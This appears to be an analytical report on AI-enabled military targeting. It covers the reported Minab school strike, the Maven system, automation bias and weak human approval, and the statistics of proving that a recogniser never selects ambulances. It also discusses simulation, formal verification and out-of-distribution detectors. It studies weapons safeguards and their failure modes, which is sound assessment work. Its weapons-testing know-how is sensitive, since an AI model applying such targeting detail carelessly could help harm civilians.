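| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
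| Defense News | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| Bo, March | At least 175 | Most |

Airwars has the best-supported figure, since its researchers identified all 157 by name. The prosecutor's total includes a fetus. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who objected that only sources tied to the Iranian government had given casualty figures. The objection was fair then, but Airwars has since checked names against independent sources. If the prosecutor's breakdown of 73 boys and 47 girls is right, the figure of 165 schoolgirls in Völkerrechtsblog is wrong.

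### The official account and its critics

Within days of the strike, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that American forces never target civilians and that a general from outside Centcom would investigate. By June the military had gone as far as saying that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars. President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened.

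Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. In October, the Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the results until after the elections at the earliest. Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials describing a document that outsiders can't read.

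Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission held that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. She didn't address the database in that reply. Bo writes that a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but a gross failure can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that such a crime requires.

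The exclusion was in force. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school. But the rule depended on a database entry, and the later checks apparently started from the same entry. In the terms of the veto example, their errors were almost perfectly correlated. If an entry is wrong, five reviewers who rely on it are about as likely to all miss the error as one reviewer is. The 2019 analyst had looked at the building instead of its label, but that one independent check wasn't connected to the others.

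### The role of AI in the strike

People misclassified the school as a base years before Maven was used in the Iran campaign, and no published evidence shows that software misclassified an image of it. Albergotti's sources therefore blamed human analysts. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

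Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. Bo wrote in March that such platforms already had functions to flag the age of data. She may have meant simpler functions than the ones Palantir added, but nobody has published enough detail to tell.

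Several things remain unknown:

- whether software or a person first recommended the school for the first day;
- whether a language model handled its file (Bo cites reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Claude);
- whether anyone asked for an automated comparison of old and new satellite images.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned stale intelligence into strikes faster and left less room for verification. Völkerrechtsblog objects that calling the strike a "human error" treats the final decision as separate from the systems that led to it. Both are right that the software can contribute without misreading anything, and the officials' remarks about over-reliance support this. It's less certain that a slower process would have saved the school, because the building had passed several reviews since 2019, at times when nobody was preparing 1,000 strikes for a single day.

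### Human approval as a safeguard

Armed forces usually offer human approval as the final safeguard, and Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. At the hearing on military AI, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that a person who approves strikes often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge what the system recommends. Ellison had all three in Kirkuk, where he could see the man's face, had a moment to look, and had soldiers who obeyed him.

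The best-known figure for time spent per target comes from Abraham's investigation of Lavender, whose sources said that officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack. The Israeli military disputes their account. There is no comparable figure for Iran. Officials said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, but that refers to preparing the lists, not to the time spent on each target.

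Staffing limits how long people can spend on each target. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a reported Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, six people could approve every target if they spent 20 seconds on each, but spending half an hour on each would take 500 people working without a break.

Reviewers at Minab apparently had a day or two but were working from the wrong record, so more time alone would not have been enough. When reviewers look only at information the system supplied, their approval mostly confirms that the proposal matches the source it came from.

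People also tend to defer to machines, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and some followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task. The missed events resemble what officials describe at Centcom, where staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound, though the experiment didn't involve officers choosing targets.

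The benefit of human approval depends on the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject. If ten of 100 proposals are wrong, reviewers who reject half of those still approve five, and reviewers who reject none approve all ten. No army appears to have published the share that reviewers reject for a system in use. More accurate software may lower that share, because when 99 of 100 proposals are right, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, and careful checking will look like wasted effort.

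Defenders of the technology reply that people make the same mistakes without it. A good example is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Albergotti compares AI targeting to self-driving cars, whose accidents get more attention than the more numerous accidents of human drivers. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Congress that AI can help to verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, both of which were needed at Minab.

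Comparing these systems' errors with human error requires data that nobody outside the military has. Feldstein himself asked how far the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors spread. A fault in a recogniser is present in every copy, whereas an analyst's misjudgement affects only the files that analyst handles.

The reply is stronger for software that can only remove targets from a list than for software that adds them. A false alarm from the first kind may lose the army a target or some time, while one from the second may kill people. Palantir's new functions seem only to remove targets, but they can catch a school on the list only if other data they read, such as a recent photograph or an analyst's note in another database, contradicts its entry.

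## What a test without failures proves about an exclusion

Before an army relies on a veto, a no-strike list or a human reviewer, it can test the arrangement by presenting many ambulances and counting how many the system selects as targets. A count of zero falls far short of proving that the system never selects an ambulance, though the supplier may report that it never does.

"The system usually finds tanks" is a claim about a proportion. If the software finds 900 of 1,000 tanks in a fair sample, its true detection rate is probably between 88 and 92%, with the 100 misses already counted. "The system never selects an ambulance" is a claim about every ambulance it will encounter, from every angle and in all weather. A thousand correct results don't prove this claim, because the system could still select the next ambulance, and one wrongful selection is enough to refute it. A mathematical proof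 can cover every case within a formally defined range, but a test can only sample cases. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) adds that testers can't know what percentage of a system's possible outputs they have tested.

What a sample can support is an upper limit on how often the system fails.

### From zero failures to an upper limit

Call each occasion on which an ambulance comes into view an encounter, and let p be the probability that the system wrongfully selects the ambulance. If p is the same in every encounter and the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is

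(1 − p)^n

A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would still get through 100 encounters without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean result would mean little. It would get through 300 only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees 300 clean encounters can reasonably rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse.

By the usual convention of 95% confidence, testers rule out every value of p that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the limit

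p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Encounters without a failure | Upper limit on p | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 in 10,000 |

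To show that the system selects fewer than one ambulance in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 encounters, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. Testers have to choose how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan for 30,000 encounters without a failure, see one failure and then continue to 47,400, they give the system two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

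The test can also reject a system that is better than required. A system that fails once in 20,000 encounters has half the allowed failure rate, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. To have about a 75% chance, it would need a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

People easily misread the 95%. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain, it means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not a 95% probability that this system is better than the limit, which also depends on what kinds of system come up for testing. Suppose one in five submitted systems never selects an ambulance and the rest do so exactly once in 10,000 encounters. After 30,000 clean encounters, the chance that the system is one of the bad ones is

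0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) = 17%

An army will also want more than one exclusion. Testing 20 categories, such as ambulances, school buses and people surrendering, in five conditions, such as snow, dusk and smoke, means testing 100 combinations. Even with the looser requirement of fewer than one wrongful selection in 1,000, each combination needs 2,995 encounters without a failure, or about 299,500 in all. Spreading 30,000 encounters evenly would leave 300 for each combination, enough for an upper limit of 1% on wrongful selections. The overall average would look much better, but the system could still select one in every 100 school buses at dusk.

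A system that failed once in 10,000 encounters in every combination would fail a tenth as often as this requirement allows, yet testers should expect about 30 failures in 299,500 encounters. They would almost certainly reject the system if the test allowed no failures, and a test that allowed some would need more encounters.

### Thirty thousand pictures of a hundred ambulances

A supplier could quickly collect 30,000 pictures by having a drone circle 100 ambulances for ten seconds each, filming at 30 frames a second. But consecutive frames show the same vehicle with the same mud, light and background, so if the software gets one right, it will probably get the next one right too.

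In the extreme case, the software either handles all 300 frames of an ambulance correctly or gets all of them wrong. The supplier then has only 100 independent trials, one per ambulance, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.01%. A system that failed on one ambulance in 10,000 would pass this test 99% of the time, but treating every frame as an independent trial would put its chance of passing at 5%.

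Real footage lies somewhere in between. A common approximation from survey statistics divides the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pictures of each ambulance and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 300 and r = 0.1, the 30,000 pictures provide about as much evidence as 970 independent ones. With r = 0.5, they provide about as much as 200. Results are also correlated across rotated, darkened or cropped copies of a picture, and across pictures of 100 different ambulances all filmed in one town on one sunny afternoon.

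Engineers have long known that software failures cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons. Inputs may drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there for a while, a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions may get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. For a drone, fog could affect its view of every vehicle on a road for an hour.

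Salako and Zhao worked out what an assessor can safely conclude without being sure that trials are independent. Assuming independence does no harm in some cases, but in others a run without failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. This is because a run without failures can come from a very reliable system or from one that rarely starts failing but then keeps failing for a long time. A few isolated failures are evidence against those long bursts. Salako and Zhao also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system can end up with even less after a long, favourable test.

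So a test report needs to give the number of different ambulances, places and days as well as the number of pictures.

### Situations the test did not sample

Even testing 30,000 different ambulances would support the limit only for encounters like those in the test. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the usual random split of a collection of pictures into training and test sets. This split makes the test pictures a fair sample of the collection, but not of what the system would encounter in war.

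Suppose a system wrongfully selects one ambulance in 100,000 when the situation is familiar and one in five when it is unfamiliar, for instance because someone has covered the vehicle with netting. If 5% of the ambulances it meets in use are unfamiliar, its failure rate in use is

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01001

or about 1 in 100. A test of 30,000 familiar encounters would have a 74% chance of finding no failure at all. The testers would then report fewer than one wrongful selection in 10,000, and the army would get a hundred times as many as that. The familiar cases contribute only about a thousandth of the total, so making the system ten times better at them would change almost nothing.

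These rates are invented, but large drops of this kind do happen, as the fifty radar classifiers showed on images from a steeper angle.

If testers know nothing about the unfamiliar cases, they have to allow for the system failing on all of them. When a share u of encounters in use is unlike anything in the test, testing alone can't push the upper limit on the failure rate below u. If u is 5%, the limit stays at 5% or more, whether the testers run 30,000 familiar encounters or 30 million. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, they would first have to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters will be of a kind they did not test.

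In this example, a test of just 300 encounters would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the encounters came from the same mix as in use, where the failure rate is 1 in 100. Such a test would be more informative than one with 30,000 familiar encounters, but testers can't randomly sample encounters from a future war.

The mix will also change because of the system. The ICRC points out that in armed conflict the user has to assume an adversary is constantly trying to trick the system. If fighters discover that netting confuses the recogniser, more of them will use it, and ambulance crews who use netting to hide from drones may become more likely to be hit.

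### Why very low failure rates defeat testing

Engineers met the same arithmetic decades ago in aircraft software. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per flight, so it must fail on fewer than three inputs in a thousand trillion. At that rate, testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

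If each input independently has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A weapon in wide use can therefore be likely to fail at least once even if its failure rate is low. A system that wrongfully selects one ambulance in 10,000 has a 63% chance of selecting at least one by the time it has encountered 10,000.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time t₀. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

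t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a period without failures, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is one half. A weapon that has gone 1,000 encounters without a failure has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 without one, and a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To match that rate with 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of that size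 to within 20% would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Safer cars would need even more miles for such an estimate, because deaths would be rarer.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, from RAND and two companies, use the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for zero failures. It hardly affects the figure of 8.8 billion miles, because 96 deaths would be expected over that distance.

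These conclusions don't apply directly to a weapons buyer. A limit of 1 in 10,000 encounters is far looser than one in a billion, and testers can show a computer pictures of ambulances instead of waiting for real ones to drive past. At ten pictures a second, it can process 30,000 in 50 minutes. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a month in use, but that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, could meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 16 days of testing. They cautioned that few real-time systems are like that, and that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right.

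The hard part of testing a targeting system is collecting the encounters. Someone has to film thousands of different ambulances with the weapon's own sensors, in the places and conditions of a future war, and establish what each vehicle was. A car company can keep collecting miles while its cars carry passengers. If an army collects encounters by using the weapon, it learns of failures when the weapon hits people it should have spared, and often, as after the strike in Lebanon, it can't tell whether the software was responsible.

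### What simulation adds

The usual response is to test in simulation, where a computer can generate any number of ambulances. By 2020 the car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that enough testing may be feasible where developers can automate it or have high confidence in a realistic simulation.

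Looking back after almost twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests possible. But other doubts then matter more, such as whether the testing equipment is sound and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is reliable. If that program counts an ambulance as a military truck, it will repeat the mistake however long the test runs.

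A simulator can produce only what its makers put in. According to the ICRC, the makers would need to know all the critical scenarios and how to recreate them faithfully, and checking the simulation's accuracy can become an endless task. If 1% of real encounters involve something the simulator can't produce, such as a kind of smoke or a local make of van, more simulated runs can't bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%.

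Developers can check a simulator by running the same scenes in simulation and in reality. If the software fails on real ambulances about as often as on their simulated copies, they have some reason to trust the simulation for scenes of that kind. But results can differ greatly, as they did for the radar classifiers that were trained on clean simulated images and got most real ones wrong. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that developers should prefer data from actual conditions when the risks of using a weapon are especially high, which is sensible where such data exist.

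Simulation is most useful for changing one thing at a time. Developers can add mud to a simulated ambulance in ten steps and see at which step the software starts to select it as a target. Testers can use the result to decide what to look for in real footage, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the battlefield.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can look for hard cases, such as muddy ambulances, ambulances under netting and farm trailers with stretchers on them, rather than wait for them to turn up by chance. This finds faults in far fewer tests. In the mixed example, where the system fails on one unfamiliar ambulance in five, a tester who tries 14 of them has a better than 95% chance of finding a failure. Reaching the same chance with only familiar ambulances would take about 300,000 tries.

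A single wrongful selection disproves the claim that a system never selects excluded targets, however the test cases were sampled. A search that finds none is much harder to interpret, because the system may be good or the testers may not have thought to try netting.

A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will normally hold 20, so a test under extreme load also covers milder ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because unobvious combinations of events cause its failures, not too much of some identifiable stress. They therefore regard stress testing mainly as a help in removing faults, and only secondarily, if at all, as a way to measure reliability. For example, a recogniser may pass a test on a muddy ambulance at dusk and then fail on a clean one at noon because it has a ladder on its roof.

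A search can help estimate the overall failure rate if the testers know how common each kind of hard case will be. They can test netted, muddy and ordinary ambulances separately, multiply each failure rate by that kind's share of encounters and add the results, as in the calculation above. This needs far fewer pictures than waiting for rare cases to appear at random. But it assumes that the list of kinds is complete and the shares are right, and in a war the opponent has some control over which kinds appear and how often.

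Developers will want to repair what the search finds. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times that expected time. The ratio rose because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. They also cite some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

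Each repair may also introduce a new fault. A change to conventional software may be confined to a few lines, but retraining a recogniser can change how it responds to any picture, so the old version's 30,000 clean encounters don't count as a test of the new one. The developers can run the same pictures again, but if they used those pictures to decide how to retrain, the new result isn't independent evidence.

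### Evidence from before the test

The zero-failure limit is based only on the test results. Strigini's group at City, University of London has objected for years that this is unrealistic for cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025 that refers to the group's work, argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions. The post still defends the simple calculation as a check, because many developers claim high levels of safety on evidence that would be inadequate even if conditions never changed.

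Zhao and colleagues show how earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing. An assessor states two numbers, a demanding target ε for the failure rate and the confidence θ, before the test, that the system meets it. Their method then assumes the worst that is consistent with those two numbers. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required limit b is at least

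θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

If the required limit is 1 in 10,000 and the target is 1 in 100,000, an assessor who is 90% confident at the start reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean encounters, instead of 30,000. One who starts at 80% needs about 17,300, and one who starts at 50% needs about 32,700, so weak earlier evidence does not reduce the testing needed.

The conclusion then depends on the 90%. Zhao and colleagues would estimate it from the share of similar systems that, after similar checks, turned out to be safe in long use. For cars, they expect much of the confidence to come from simple safety components, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can build and verify these without machine learning. The nearest equivalent in a weapon is the software that compares coordinates with a no-strike list. Good evidence about that software supports exclusions based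 on location, but it doesn't show that the weapon can recognise an ambulance on the road.

A supplier may point instead to its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what such a record is worth to someone with no other information. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes give a probability of 11/12, or 92%, and it takes 18 to reach 95%. These figures assume that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 seem very similar, yet the newer one marked targets in satellite images far more often.

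Experience with expert judgement also suggests caution. Strigini (2025) observes in the slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that intensive and expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and not necessarily because of dishonesty. An assessor who puts 90% into the formula ought to know how often earlier assessors who said 90% were right.

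### Comparing with people instead of demanding zero

People also mistake ambulances for military vehicles, so it may be unreasonable to expect perfection from software. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* suggests that armies may have to accept some risk of failure and should compare a system with the alternatives, including a person doing the same job. Using human performance as the standard also makes testing easier. If crews wrongfully select one ambulance in 1,000, about 3,000 encounters with ambulances without a wrongful selection would be enough to show that the software does no worse.

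The comparison needs a reliable failure rate for people. Kalra and Paddock took theirs from official statistics on nearly three trillion miles of driving a year. No such figure exists for how often soldiers wrongly select ambulances as targets. An army could produce one by showing the same footage to trained crews and to the software. If the crews wrongly selected 30 of 3,000 ambulances and the software 10, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. But crews in a quiet room are not under fire, and they can't radio a unit near the vehicle or wait for a better view, as they might in the field. The test could therefore overstate or understate how accurate they are in combat.

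Deaths can also rise even when the error rate per encounter falls. Suppose crews examine 1,000 ambulances a month and wrongly select one. Software with half that error rate that examines 20,000 a month would wrongly select ten. Armies buy these systems partly to examine more and strike faster, so a fair comparison has to include the number of encounters.

The errors may also fall on different people. If crews confuse ambulances with trucks mainly at night, and software confuses them whenever they have a local paint scheme, the risk to towns that use that paint could change greatly even if the total number of errors stays the same. An average over familiar cases will also make the software look better against crews than it should, because it leaves out unfamiliar cases such as a vehicle covered in netting, where a person may at least wonder what is underneath.

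Self-driving cars that are only a little better than human drivers may be worth accepting early, because use on the road can speed up learning. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the trade-off between small risks in the short term and larger safety gains later. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends a similar but more cautious approach, in which an army first allows only a few functions and then permits riskier unsupervised tasks step by step. Gradual use has an advantage over releasing everything at once because it limits the number of encounters while evidence accumulates.

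The argument from learning carries over less well to weapons. Civilians near a new weapon bear the early risks but may never see the later gains, whereas road users share both. An army can also learn only from the wrongful selections it finds out about, and it has less access to the places it strikes than a car company has to its own crashes.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when a requirement is beyond what anyone can demonstrate, society can do without the system, use it with limited confidence or set a less strict requirement. They considered the last option a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by stretching the technical evidence. For an exclusion, that would mean replacing "never an ambulance" with a stated rate, such as one in 10,000, and having someone with the proper authority accept that ambulances could be targeted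 at that rate.

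## Formal proofs and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A test covers a finite number of images, and a system used in war will receive others. Engineers can try to prove in advance that the system behaves correctly on a range of inputs, or they can add software that detects unfamiliar inputs during use and stops the system from acting on them. Either approach can support some exclusions, but neither removes the need for testing.

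### What a verifier proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement. For an image classifier, the requirement usually concerns small changes to one picture. Let x be a picture of an ambulance that the classifier labels correctly, and let ε be a small number. The requirement is that no picture x′ within distance ε of x gets a different label:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the "ambulance" score of x′ is higher than its score for any other class

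If ε is two shades of grey, each pixel can take up to five values, so a 100-by-100-pixel picture has up to 5 to the power of 10,000 such neighbours, too many to test one by one.

A verifier covers them all by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose the picture has only one pixel, with a brightness a between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network computes

ambulance score = 2a + 0.3

truck score = 2a

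The ambulance score is always 0.3 higher than the truck score, so the label never changes. A simple verifier that calculates each score's range separately gets 1.1 to 1.5 for ambulance and 0.8 to 1.2 for truck. These ranges overlap, so it can't rule out "truck". But if it splits the brightness range into 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and repeats the calculation, the ambulance score is at least 0.1 higher in each half, which proves that the label doesn't change.

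Real verifiers pass such ranges through the network layer by layer. The best ones also track how the scores rise and fall together, which would give the exact difference of 0.3 here without any splitting. Where the ranges are still too wide, they split the problem and try again, a method called branch and bound. The amount of computation grows quickly. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and the verifier may have to consider both cases for every unit whose input has a sign it can't determine. Thirty such units have about a billion combinations, so a verifier may run out of time before it completes the proof or finds a picture that breaks the requirement.

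### How large a network can be

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which thirteen tools tried to settle more than 3,600 requirements. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on three of the problem sets:

| Networks | Learned numbers per network | Inputs that can vary | Requirements proved or refuted |
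|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifiers for small colour photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The aircraft problems once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Difficulty depends on the number of variable inputs as well as the size of the network, so a network with 68 million learned parameters is manageable when only five inputs can vary. The photograph set is harder than average because it excludes the easiest cases.

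The organisers also entered VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million learned parameters and 150,528 inputs, but its inclusion does not mean that the tools could prove much about it. The contest's vision transformers, which are the same type of network as many general-purpose models, had fewer than 80,000 learned parameters and labelled only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The models that Vals AI tested are far larger.

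Training a classifier to make guarantees easier to prove also tends to lower its accuracy. In one contest set, developers had trained classifiers for this purpose on small photographs of ten kinds of object. With ε at 2 shades out of 255, one classifier labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% that the label was correct and would stay correct. A classifier of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 shades, labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. An army is unlikely to buy a recogniser that mislabels about four pictures in ten, even if its correct labels are more stable.

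These proofs also cover only changes that are tiny compared with those in a war. Another contest set involves a moving camera, as a drone would, but its examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

The verifiers can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can differ between machines. A weapons maker would have to verify the version of the network that runs on the weapon's chip.

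### Why nobody can prove "never a civilian"

To prove that a system never selects a civilian, a verifier needs a description that covers every input showing one. Such a description is easy to write for the aircraft networks, because their inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed. An engineer can specify a range of these values and require that the network never give a certain piece of advice within it. A camera's inputs are pixel values, and learned recognisers are needed largely because no one can write a formula over pixels that picks out all the pictures of civilians and nothing else.

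The ε requirement avoids the problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. A proof can then show that the network will still classify a photographed ambulance as an ambulance when the pixels get slightly lighter or darker, even if an opponent chooses the changes to mislead it. But two photographs of the same ambulance taken a second apart will normally differ by much more than two shades at many pixels, so proofs for 30,000 photographs leave out nearly every other picture of an ambulance.

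Some researchers replace the missing formula with an image generator, a network that turns a few numbers into a picture. A verifier can then try to prove that the classifier never labels any picture made from numbers in a given range as a target. The contest includes generated road scenes with a vehicle at a stated distance, and handwritten digits that a generator slants by varying amounts. This covers more realistic changes than changes to shades of grey. But the generator also learned from examples, so the proof covers only the ambulances it can generate, and may leave out a farm trailer with a stretcher on it.

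Most existing requirements also concern a network's ability to find things. In the contest's object-detection set, a network proposes 845 boxes in each picture, and at least one must still find the right object after small changes to the picture. To prove an exclusion, the verifier would have to show that none of the 845 boxes marks the ambulance as a target.

Even a perfect description would not help much with legal status. If the same picture could show a fighter or a civilian, the only classifier that provably never selects a civilian is one that never selects anyone who looks like that, and a weapon that never fires would also meet this requirement.

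Engineers can support an exclusion by formally verifying the ordinary software around the recogniser. For example, they can prove that the weapon always cancels an attack when the ambulance recogniser's score exceeds its threshold. They still have to test whether an ambulance produces such a score.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how closely it resembles the training data. If the resemblance is too weak, the system abstains, meaning it withholds its answer. Detectors differ mainly in what they measure to produce the score.

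The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence and reject any picture whose highest score is too low. They need no extra training, but they miss any unfamiliar object that gets a high score, such as the ambulance that scored 94% for "truck".

Others treat the features that the network computed for a picture as a point in space and measure distances in this feature space. Pictures of tanks tend to lie near one another, and an unfamiliar object should lie further away. Some detectors measure the distance to the nearest training picture. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far the point z lies from the centre μ of a class, allowing for how much the class normally varies in each direction:

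d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here Σ records that variation. If tanks typically vary by 2 units in one feature and by 10 in an unrelated one, a deviation of 6 units counts as 3 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

Reconstruction detectors use a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. They score how unfamiliar a picture is by how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. A network trained only on tanks should rebuild a tank well and a bus badly. But it may also rebuild a plain, smooth object well, even if it was never trained on one, because there is little detail to get wrong.

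Developers then have to choose a threshold. They usually have no representative sample of unfamiliar objects, so they run the detector on familiar pictures and choose what share to accept. To accept 95%, they put the threshold at the score that 5% of the pictures exceed. This determines how many familiar objects the system will reject if conditions stay the same, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will catch.

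*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) shows that a threshold chosen from training data can work very badly. Lee and Kim trained classifiers on five vehicle types from MSTAR, the public collection of military radar images, and kept another five types as unknowns. With all 1,784 training images, a Mahalanobis detector with a preset threshold handled 99% of the known vehicles correctly but caught only 9% of the unknown ones, so it let almost everything through. With a tenth of the images, it caught every unknown vehicle but handled only 2% of the known ones correctly, which would have made a weapon that relied on it useless.

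### Results on infrared and radar images

Researchers often report a figure called AUROC, or AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) uses the US Army's heat images of vehicles, which the Army provides for developing target recognition. The system multiplies the classifier's confidence by the score of a separate network that judges whether the object fits the class. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2022) uses the MSTAR radar images. Inkawhich, working at the Air Force Research Laboratory, trained his classifier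 to give every class the same probability when it received unrelated radar images, mostly of ships.

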